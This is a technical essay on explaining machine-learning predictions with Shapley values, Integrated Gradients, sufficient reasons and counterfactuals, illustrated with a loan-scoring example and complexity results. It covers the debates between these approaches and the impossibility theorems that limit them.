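| Job | 70 |
| Debt | 42.5 |
| Arrears | 40 |
| Job and debt | 65 |
| Job and arrears | 55 |
| Debt and arrears | 35 |
| All three | 50 |

We can learn the values of three features in six orders. Each row below shows how much the expected score changes as we learn each value in one of those orders.

| Order | Job | Debt | Arrears |
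|---|---|---|---|
| Job, debt, arrears | +22.5 | −5 | −15 |
| Job, arrears, debt | +22.5 | −5 | −15 |
| Debt, job, arrears | +22.5 | −5 | −15 |
| Debt, arrears, job | +15 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Arrears, job, debt | +15 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Arrears, debt, job | +15 | −5 | −7.5 |
| **Average** | **+18.75** | **−5** | **−11.25** |

The scores add up to +2.5, the difference between 50 and 47.5. Debt contributes the same amount whatever order the features are considered in, because it does not interact with any other feature. Arrears lower the prediction by 15 points if we already know about the job but by only 7.5 if we don't, since a clean record might then have added nothing.

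A second possible reference for the same applicant is someone with a stable job, low debt and no recent arrears, who scores 90. Both applicants have a stable job, so learning about the job never changes the prediction, and its importance score is 0. High debt always lowers the prediction by 10 points, and recent arrears always lower it by 30. A third reference is an applicant with none of the three advantages, who scores 20.

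| Reference | Reference score | Job | Debt | Arrears | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 47.5 | +18.75 | −5 | −11.25 | +2.5 |
| Applicant with all three | 90 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| Applicant with none | 20 | +30 | 0 | 0 | +30 |

The job has the largest score against the population average and a score of zero against the ideal applicant. The model, applicant and method are the same in both calculations, and only the contrast differs. Each row is a correct answer to a different question: why the applicant scored 50 rather than the average, rather than 90, or rather than 20. The population average is a poor choice for explaining why the lender didn't approve the loan. It gives a positive total for a refused application, because the applicant scored slightly above average and the calculation doesn't include the approval threshold of 60.

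We can also explain the decision by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. In the same population, three of the eight kinds of applicant are approved, so the reference value is 0.375. The Shapley values are about +0.21 for the job and −0.29 each for debt and arrears, whereas arrears counted for more than twice as much as debt when we explained the score.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of v for every set of features, and the number of sets grows from eight with three features to more than a million with 20. Programs usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders or sets instead. TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute them exactly in reasonable time.

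Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, found another way to estimate them. They showed that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and weights each altered input by

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of features left on and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are on, which forces the fit to match those two outputs exactly and so guarantees completeness. Among the rest, inputs with almost all or almost none of their features get the most weight, whereas LIME favours only inputs close to the original. In the loan example, all six partial combinations get the same weight, and the fit returns +18.75, −5 and −11.25.

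### What the axioms settle

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the whole difference to be explained.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a sum of simpler functions, the scores for v are the sums of the scores for those functions.

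The loan formula shows how these axioms determine the scores. Linearity lets us treat each term separately. The term 30J is 30 for the applicant and averages 15 in the population, a difference of 15 points. By the dummy axiom, debt and arrears get none of this difference, so by completeness the job gets all of it. By the same reasoning, debt gets the −5 from the term 10D.

The term 30JA averages 7.5 but is 0 for the applicant. Learning only about the job raises its expected value by 7.5, and learning only about the arrears lowers it by 7.5. These effects add up to 0, but the term ends up 7.5 points below its average, so the remaining −7.5 belongs to the combination of the two features. By symmetry, each feature gets half of that, or −3.75. The job's total is 15 + 7.5 − 3.75 = 18.75, and the arrears' total is −7.5 − 3.75 = −11.25.

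The equal split is a convention about fairness rather than a fact about the loan model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that dropping symmetry, dummy or linearity allows other ways of dividing the total. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from different axioms. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

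Integrated Gradients also has an axiomatic defence. Besides completeness, dummy and linearity, Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs must get identical scores. They then use symmetry to argue for the straight line over other paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It supplies four repaired versions, each identifying Integrated Gradients as the only method in a specified class that satisfies a particular set of axioms. One set combines completeness, linearity and dummy with an axiom called symmetric monotonicity.

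Two methods can therefore both be "unique" and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller number and so it alone limits the output, which is why Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method's answer seems "somewhat subjective".

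Shapley values are also unique only for a given v, and the axioms don't specify how to choose it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) survey the ways researchers have defined v for machine-learning models. They argue that the resulting scores differ so much that the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular set.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

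Most models can't run with an input missing, so an analyst has to supply values for it. Marginal averaging uses values from randomly chosen members of the population, while conditional averaging uses only members who share the known values. The two methods give the same result in the loan population because its features are independent, but their results can differ sharply when features are related.

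Suppose a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input, x₂, which always equals x₁. Both inputs are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain the prediction when both are 1.

| | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
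| **Score of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

Marginal averaging gives the copy, x₂, no credit because changing it doesn't affect the output. Conditional averaging gives it half the credit because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁ and can predict the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their case for marginal averaging on the difference between observing a feature's value and setting it. Feeding the model a different x₂ sets that input and leaves x₁ unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but assumed independent features to simplify the computation, which amounts to marginal averaging. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal average the correct quantity and think later attempts to "improve" on it were a mistake.

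Sundararajan and Najmi add that, in practice, conditional averaging may give a large score to a feature that an auditor required the model to ignore, even if the model does ignore it. The model then looks as if it had broken the rule. They tested this with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of ten features. Conditional averaging gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v, and under conditional averaging v depends on the data as well as the model.

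Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. With d features there are 2^d combinations of known values, and few people in a dataset may share even one precise measurement with the person in question. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case where every one of a patient's values is unique. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets the full difference and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. Counting similar patients as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how similar they had to be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names the extra modelling needed to estimate these averages as a disadvantage of the conditional version.

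Kumar and colleagues show algebraically that redundant features cause another difficulty. In the loan example, suppose the lender's records also contain a copy of the job feature, and the formula doesn't use the copy. If we score the copy too, conditional averaging gives both job features +10 and moves the arrears' score from −11.25 to −12.5, even though the formula is the same as before.

One argument for conditional averaging is that marginal averaging evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 for the copied feature. This is harmless for f = x₁, but not for f = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂). The extra term is zero for every real case, so the two models always agree in practice. Yet for the second model, marginal averaging gives x₁ a score of +3 and x₂ a score of −2.5, because it includes outputs for impossible inputs. Conditional averaging still gives 0.25 to each. Kumar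 and colleagues describe a more realistic version, in which one feature is the product of two others and replacing it alone breaks the relationship. A model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

Another reason to prefer conditional scores is that they can reflect indirect influence. A lender's model may leave out a protected attribute but use a close proxy, such as neighbourhood. Conditional averaging can still give the attribute a score, as it did for body mass index in the mortality model that left it out. Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional averaging in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), but they also write that a non-zero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". These positions are compatible only if "influence" includes what a feature reveals about the others, and advocates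 of marginal averaging deny that it does.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because each option has serious problems. Some researchers have tried to reduce the conflict. Frye and colleagues, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, give up symmetry and count only orders in which causes come before their effects, so an original feature can receive all the credit and its copy none. This requires causal knowledge that the analyst may not have. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead connects the marginal and conditional versions by decomposing the Shapley value. It recommends the marginal version for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise their chances. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that the choice should depend on the purpose.

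### Reporting the assumptions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from such disputes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." It traces the differences between methods to the reference, the treatment of missing features, the path, the way a program alters inputs, and the rules some methods use to pass credit backwards through a network. If two methods differ in these respects, their disagreement may reveal nothing about the model.

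The paper proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that report importance scores:

| Part of the checklist | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| The question | the model and the exact output; what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the scores; the reference |
| The method | how features are removed; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms hold; the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error |
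| The evidence | whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses that apply |

Its example of a credit-risk model shows that such a report can fit in a paragraph. The output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns of data, and the reference is a sample of 1,000 training records. The method is TreeSHAP with marginal averaging. The example also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method treats them.

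For the refused applicant, the explanation with the job at +18.75 and the one with the job at 0 would differ only in the entry for the reference, and that entry would show a reader why the scores differ. But the checklist doesn't determine which reference is appropriate, and it is presented as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the axioms themselves. They show that completeness and the dummy axiom alone fix the scores of any model that depends on one feature. Adding linearity makes the scores of any smooth model equal its gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If a method's scores also change only gradually when the model changes, the remainder has a limit that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive because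 they push methods towards Gradient × Input, and that its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images, may carry over.

In the loan model, the gradients at the applicant's values are 30, 10 and 30, and the distances from the population average are +½, −½ and −½. Multiplying them gives +15, −5 and −15. The Shapley values are +18.75, −5 and −11.25, and the gaps of 3.75 come entirely from the product of job and arrears. The argument is strongest for nearly linear models like this one. For a model with many features and strong curvature, the limit on the remainder can be so loose that methods satisfying the axioms may differ widely from Gradient × Input and from one another.

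Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build scores up from simple models that return 1 inside a box-shaped region of inputs and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how much credit each feature gets for each box. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, so the analyst's decision determines the scores for the whole model, provided that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. Each score is a weighted average of the model's outputs, and choosing a method means choosing the weights. Some choices reproduce existing methods, including versions that use marginal averages and versions that use conditional ones.

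This approach gives up completeness but still requires a judgement about which inputs should count. With one natural choice of weights, a feature's score is the average output among cases that share its value. For the refused applicant, that gives 70 for the job, 42.5 for debt and 40 for arrears. These are the expected scores from the first step of the Shapley calculation, before it divides credit among the features. They don't add up to the applicant's 50, and a reader would need to know the population average of 47.5 to see that the job raised the expected score while the other two features lowered it.

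## Explanations that are not scores, and how they change which models are explainable

Importance scores divide a prediction among the features, but other explanations name the features that determined the decision. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Both explain a decision, such as the refusal, rather than a number, such as the score of 50, and neither requires a reference. They can differ from importance scores in which features they identify as important and in which types of model they can easily explain.

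### Reasons and reversals in the loan example

Let f be the decision, x the input and S a set of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call S sufficient if

f(x_S; z₋S) = f(x) for every possible input z

The left-hand side is the decision for a mixed input, which takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The complete input is always sufficient, but citing all of it explains nothing, so researchers look for sets that stop being sufficient if any feature is dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call such a set an abductive explanation and treat it as an answer to a "why?" question.

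To find the sufficient reasons for the refusal, we can hold some of the applicant's values fixed and let the others vary:

| Values held fixed | Possible scores | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 50, 60, 80, 90 | no |
| High debt | 20, 50, 80 | no |
| Recent arrears | 20, 30, 50, 60 | no |
| Stable job, high debt | 50, 80 | no |
| Stable job, recent arrears | 50, 60 | no |
| High debt, recent arrears | 20, 50 | yes |

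High debt and recent arrears together are the only sufficient reason, because with both fixed the score cannot exceed 50, whatever the job.

For counterfactual explanations, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give this definition:

minimise θ(δ) subject to f(x ⊕ δ) = y′

Here δ is the change, x ⊕ δ is the input after the change, y′ is the desired decision and θ is the penalty for the change. If every changed feature carries the same penalty, the applicant has two equally good counterfactuals: low debt and a clean record. A different penalty could make one better than the other. Artelt and colleagues stress that the right penalty depends on the application, although many software packages default to a standard mathematical distance. They also describe semi-factual explanations, which take the form "even if".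 For example, the lender would have refused the loan even if this applicant had not had a stable job.

A set of fixed values guarantees the refusal only if it blocks every reversal. Changing either debt or arrears alone would reverse the refusal, so a sufficient reason has to fix both. In general, each sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every minimal reversal, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Huang trace this result to R. Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal reversal.

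One decision can have several sufficient reasons. For example, a model approves an applicant with a stable job, low debt and a clean record. The job is enough for approval when combined with either low debt or the clean record. Losing the job would reverse the approval, as would acquiring both high debt and arrears. Neither change includes an unnecessary feature, but losing the job is the smallest possible change because it involves only one feature. Bassan and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of minimality because finding the smallest set of features is often much harder than finding a set with no unnecessary features.

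### The logical case against Shapley values

For the refused applicant, Shapley values give a different explanation from the sufficient reason and the counterfactuals. The values below use the average applicant as the reference.

| Feature | Shapley value for the score | Shapley value for the decision | In a sufficient reason? | Reverses the refusal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | +18.75 | +5/24 | no | no |
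| Debt | −5 | −7/24 | yes | yes |
| Arrears | −11.25 | −7/24 | yes | yes |

Debt has the smallest value for the score, yet changing it is enough to get the loan. The job has the largest value for the score but appears in no sufficient reason. Its value for the decision is smaller in magnitude than the other two, but not zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider such results a reason to abandon Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that when the model's output is a class coded as 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely, Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

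One of their examples has the same logical form as the lender's rule, which approves anyone who has a stable job and either low debt or a clean record. In loan terms, the applicant has no stable job, high debt and a clean record. The lack of a stable job guarantees refusal, so debt and record are irrelevant. Debt still gets a Shapley value of −0.042 and record +0.083, compared with −0.417 for the job.

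In another example, a relevant feature has a value of zero. The example works like a panel of two referees with a switch that determines whose vote counts. Both referees vote yes, and the switch selects the second. The switch is relevant because "the second referee's vote counts, and it is yes" is a sufficient reason for the positive result. If we know only that the first referee voted yes, learning that the second's vote counts lowers the expected output by ¼. If we know only that the second referee voted yes, learning it raises the expected output by ¼. The switch makes no difference in the other cases, so the two effects cancel and its value is zero.

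An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva construct a model with four on/off features that outputs 1 if the fourth is on and exactly two of the other three are on. When all four are on, the output is 0. Having the first three on guarantees this output whether or not the fourth is on, yet each of the three has a Shapley value of about −0.12, while the irrelevant fourth has about +0.17.

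Huang and Marques-Silva prove that models with these faults exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. They also show that, with n features, an irrelevant feature receives weight in at least about 2^(2^(n−1)) models. That is a small share of the 2^(2^n) possible models, roughly 250 out of 65,536 when there are four features. They describe the bound as loose, so the true share may be much larger, but the proof does not establish how often an analyst would meet the problem. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) provides better evidence on that point, reporting the same faults in publicly available decision trees and decision diagrams.

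### Replies and repairs

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to answer a different question. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge a similar objection to earlier criticism of explanation tools, that some of these tools aim to rank features, not to select a sufficient set. A Shapley value compares the applicant with a population, and by that comparison the job did help, since the lender approves 75% of applicants with a stable job but only 37.5% of applicants overall. A sufficient reason involves no such comparison and includes only what guarantees the refusal. The job's Shapley value therefore correctly describes how the job moved this applicant away from the average, and it misleads only someone who wants to know what settled the refusal.

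Taking the signs of the values into account removes part of the conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva compare only the sizes of the values. But the job's value is positive, so it counted towards approval and is an unlikely reason for a refusal. If we rank the features by how strongly they push towards the model's decision, debt and arrears come first and the job comes last. In all the worked examples in *A Refutation*, this ranking puts every relevant feature above every irrelevant one. However, a few small examples can't establish a general rule, and the ranking doesn't show where the relevant features end. For example, the high debt of the applicant without a job pushes slightly towards refusal, even though having no job was already enough to refuse them.

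Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate some of this, pointing out that earlier advocates promised a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". The dispute is about what "influence" means. The dummy axiom guarantees a zero only if learning the feature's value never changes the expected output, and learning about the job often changes it. Huang and Marques-Silva instead count a feature as influential only if it is necessary for some guarantee of the decision or some reversal of it. They warn that a reader might think the fourth feature's positive value means it could help change the output from 0 to 1, which is false because no minimal reversal includes it.

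The critique has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, and the paper recommends that readers see the public reviews. The journal *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes v, the function that gives the value of each set of features. The aim is to obtain a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voting power. One suitable function, defined in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values*, equals 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 otherwise. With this function, debt and arrears each get ½ and the job gets 0. In the referee example, the second referee's vote gets 2/3, and the first referee's vote and the switch each get 1/6.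 Huang and Marques-Silva also propose a score, based on a list of all the sufficient reasons, that is zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones.

These repairs lose some information. The new scores measure each feature's share in guaranteeing a refusal, so the applicant no longer learns that the job counted in their favour. The scores also take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva warn that listing every sufficient reason is difficult for complex models, and that any version of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm, even for some models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to calculate.

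### How hard each explanation is to compute

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so a table can answer any question about it. With 50 yes/no features, there would be more than a quadrillion inputs, and a program would have to exploit the model's structure instead of checking them all. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Five classes matter here:

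- **P:** a program can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, for instance with the square of the input's size.
- **NP:** whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that a program can check quickly.
- **coNP:** whenever the answer is no, there is evidence for it that a program can check quickly.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** a yes also has short evidence, but checking that evidence may itself require solving an NP problem.
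- **#P:** the task is to count solutions rather than to decide whether one exists.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem that is hard for any of the last four classes.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare models. It defines one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier class for that type. It analyses decision trees, neural networks and perceptrons (linear models that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold). *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives the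 corresponding results for exact Shapley values when the features are independent.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
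| What are the Shapley values? | P | P for linear regression, #P-hard for logistic regression | #P-hard (with sigmoid units) |

In a linear model, each feature acts separately, which makes both kinds of logical explanation easy to find. A program ranks the features by how strongly they support the current decision. To find the smallest reversal, it changes them in that order until the decision flips. It finds the smallest sufficient reason by holding features fixed in the same order until the remaining ones can no longer flip the decision.

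The lender's rule can be written as a linear model that approves an applicant when 2J + D + A is at least 3. For the refused applicant, high debt and arrears each support the refusal by 1 point, while the job opposes it by 2. Changing either debt or arrears reverses the decision, and keeping both as they are guarantees the refusal. In linear models, the right importance ranking therefore also produces the counterfactual and the sufficient reason.

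In a decision tree, the smallest reversal is easy to find, but the smallest sufficient reason can be hard to find. A program can find the smallest reversal by going through the endpoints that give the opposite decision, counting how many of the applicant's values would have to change to reach each one, and choosing the lowest count. A sufficient reason has to rule out all those endpoints at once, and finding the fewest features that do so is a covering problem, which is often hard. Neural networks can compute any logical formula, so reasoning about them can be as hard as reasoning about formulas.

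Shapley values are easy to compute for a different set of models. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, with independent features, computing them is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For linear regression, the average output is the output for the average input. For a tree, a program can add up the contributions of the endpoints. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, and the curve rules out any such shortcut. An analyst who explains the weighted sum instead of the probability can use the same shortcut as for linear regression.

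Which simple model is more explainable therefore depends on the kind of explanation. Logistic regression with a threshold is a linear model in Barceló and colleagues' sense, so its smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find, but exact Shapley values for its probabilities are not. For a decision tree, Shapley values are easy to compute, but smallest sufficient reasons are hard to find. Neural networks do badly on every row of the table.

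Shapley values are even harder to compute without the assumption that features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that, with conditional averages, the problem can be NP-hard even for a model that only returns the value of one feature. If the averages come directly from a dataset, computing Shapley values is #P-hard. TreeSHAP therefore cannot be both exact and fast for conditional averages of this kind unless widely held assumptions about complexity are wrong.

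### Relaxing the guarantee

An absolute guarantee can require so many features that the explanation becomes useless, so researchers also study sets that fix the decision with at least a chosen probability. Suppose, as before, that each of the three loan features is independently 1 half the time. High debt alone makes a refusal 75% likely, so it counts as a sufficient reason at a threshold of 75%. Adding that the applicant has a stable job lowers the probability to 50%. A larger set can be worse than a smaller one, so a program can't simply start with all the features and discard them one at a time. Bassan and colleagues report that, for decision trees, even finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard under this definition. The same task is in P when the guarantee is absolute.

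They also find that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations. The value of a set of features is now the probability that fixing them preserves the decision, averaged over all inputs. In the loan example, this is the chance that two random applicants who share those features get the same decision. It is about 81% if they share the job feature and 56% if they share only debt or only arrears. The job feature is therefore the most informative one for the model as a whole, even though it is irrelevant to this applicant's refusal.

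Adding a feature never lowers this average, so a program can discard features one at a time. Bassan and colleagues prove that if the program computes the probabilities from a fixed dataset, it can find a global set with no unnecessary features in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. The corresponding local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* finds that, when the guarantees must be absolute, selecting a sufficient set is harder globally than locally for linear models, but easier globally for decision trees and neural networks.

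Artelt and colleagues review counterfactuals and find that computing the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision is hard for ensembles of models and for most single models. The exceptions among single models are decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers (models in which raising a given feature always pushes the decision the same way). Requiring the changed input to be plausible also seems to make the problem hard. Under certain assumptions, even finding a change close to the smallest is hard. They argue that this matters for legislation, because a law might require explanations that nobody can compute efficiently.

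Checking that a change works is much easier than checking that it is the best one. Running the model once confirms that low debt would have led to an approval, but showing that no better change exists means ruling out all the alternatives. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar difference in difficulty among the types of explanation it defines for models written as logical formulas. A program can verify three of the types in time proportional to the number of features, while verifying five others is coNP-complete.

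In practice, developers use heuristics. According to Artelt and colleagues, common methods for finding counterfactuals return a change that alters the prediction but can't guarantee that it is the smallest such change. Heuristic sufficient reasons are less dependable. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports that the feature sets returned by tools such as Anchors, which treat the model as a black box, are insufficient in the vast majority of cases.

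Complexity classes describe the worst case, so a particular neural network may be easier to explain than the table suggests. Approximation can also help. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently approximate how many inputs get a yes from a linear model, but not from a neural network. They don't present computational difficulty as the definitive measure of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people and their own ranking depends on the questions they chose. A program might quickly find a sufficient reason with 300 features, for example, but no applicant would understand it.

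### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules, for high-stakes decisions, rather than use black boxes and explain them afterwards. A separate explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Rudin also argued that when the features are meaningful and well structured, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

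The loan formula shows the appeal of this argument, because anyone who can read it knows exactly how the score of 50 was calculated, without choosing a reference or a way of removing features. But reading a simple model does not always give a short reason for a decision, and Marques-Silva calls the natural interpretability of such models a myth. On this view, an interpretable explanation must be short and contain nothing unnecessary.

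Suppose the lender writes its rule as a decision tree that checks the job first, then debt, then arrears. The refused applicant follows the path "stable job, high debt, recent arrears, refusal", which includes the job even though the refusal does not depend on it. Checking debt and arrears first would fix this path but add unnecessary conditions to others. An applicant with high debt, a clean record and no job would see all three conditions, although having no job was enough for refusal.

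Rule lists can have the opposite fault and omit a necessary condition. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a list of six rules and a default, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does. The fourth rule assigns class 0 if features 4 and 6 are on. Consider an input in which only those two features are on. Having those two on doesn't guarantee class 0, because if features 1 and 3 were also on, the first rule would assign class 1. The only sufficient reason includes feature 3 being off, which is not a condition of the fourth rule.

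These examples weaken the claim that simple models need no separate explanation, but they don't favour black boxes. For a decision tree, a program can find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features in polynomial time, and a reader can check it against the tree. For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete.

Haufe and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that even someone who can read every weight in a model may not know which features are suppressor variables. A large weight may belong to a suppressor or, if the features are independent, show that the model is combining separate pieces of evidence. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the data. They extend this objection to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They accept that a model with few features leaves people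 with less to investigate, but a feature with a non-zero weight may still be a suppressor. The objection does not affect an applicant or a loan officer who only wants to know how the model arrived at 50.

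## What a score does and does not reveal about changing an input

People often treat a feature's importance score as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of a doctor who uses a patient's SHAP values to predict the effect of treating the highlighted measurement. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), which uses machine learning to flag job advertisements that may lead to labour exploitation, takes the sign of a SHAP value to show whether a feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk.

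Even in a simple model, the sign of a feature's score does not always show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. In the loan formula, low debt adds 10 points for every applicant, but the refused applicant's Shapley value for debt is −5 because their debt is high. Likewise, an advertisement that lacks a suspicious phrase may get a negative score for the phrase, although adding it would raise the predicted risk. If the model is linear, a reader can correct for this by dividing the score by the feature's value minus its average. For debt, −5 divided by −½ gives the correct effect of 10 points.

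That correction can fail if the model responds nonlinearly to features or combines them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many models, no way of interpreting the scores can reliably show how the output responds to a small change in the case's inputs.

### Different models with the same scores

Two models can give an input the same score but respond differently when it changes. Say each model has a single input, which is 1 in the case we want to explain and 0 in the reference. The first model returns its input unchanged. The second model's output climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 1 as the input reaches 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the prediction minus the reference prediction, so the input gets a score of 1 in both models. But if the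 input rises from 1 to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1, while the second's keeps falling at the same rate, to 0.8.

The score covers the whole distance from the reference to the input, but the question is about the effect of a small change from the input. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the second model's slope of 4 where the output rises and −2 where it falls, and gets 1. The gradient at the input distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second.

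The same thing can happen in the loan example. Take an applicant with no stable job, high debt and recent arrears, and suppose that another lender uses the formula 20 + 37.5J + 10D + 7.5A. With the average applicant as the reference, the two formulas give this applicant identical explanations:

| | 20 + 30J + 10D + 30JA | 20 + 37.5J + 10D + 7.5A |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| This applicant's score | 20 | 20 |
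| Shapley value of the job | −18.75 | −18.75 |
| Shapley value of debt | −5 | −5 |
| Shapley value of arrears | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| Score with a clean record instead | 20 | 27.5 |

A clean record would add 7.5 points under the second formula and nothing under the first, where it helps only people with stable jobs. The applicant can't tell from the scores which formula the lender uses unless they know something else about it, for instance that it is linear.

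### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues study how a model's output responds when one feature changes within a chosen distance of the case. They frame this as a hypothesis test in which a reader who sees only the importance scores must decide whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as an output that rises when the feature rises.

The reader's sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and the reader's specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Both are for the least favourable model in the class being considered. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. Guessing at any other rate also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 100%.

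The theorem states that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, then for every rule the reader might use,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

So no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing, as the one-input example shows. A reader who sees a score of 1 answers "rising" with some probability q, which must be the same for both models because the score is the same. The reader is then right about the rising model with probability q and about the falling one with probability 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or less, so the worst case over all models can't be better than 1/2.

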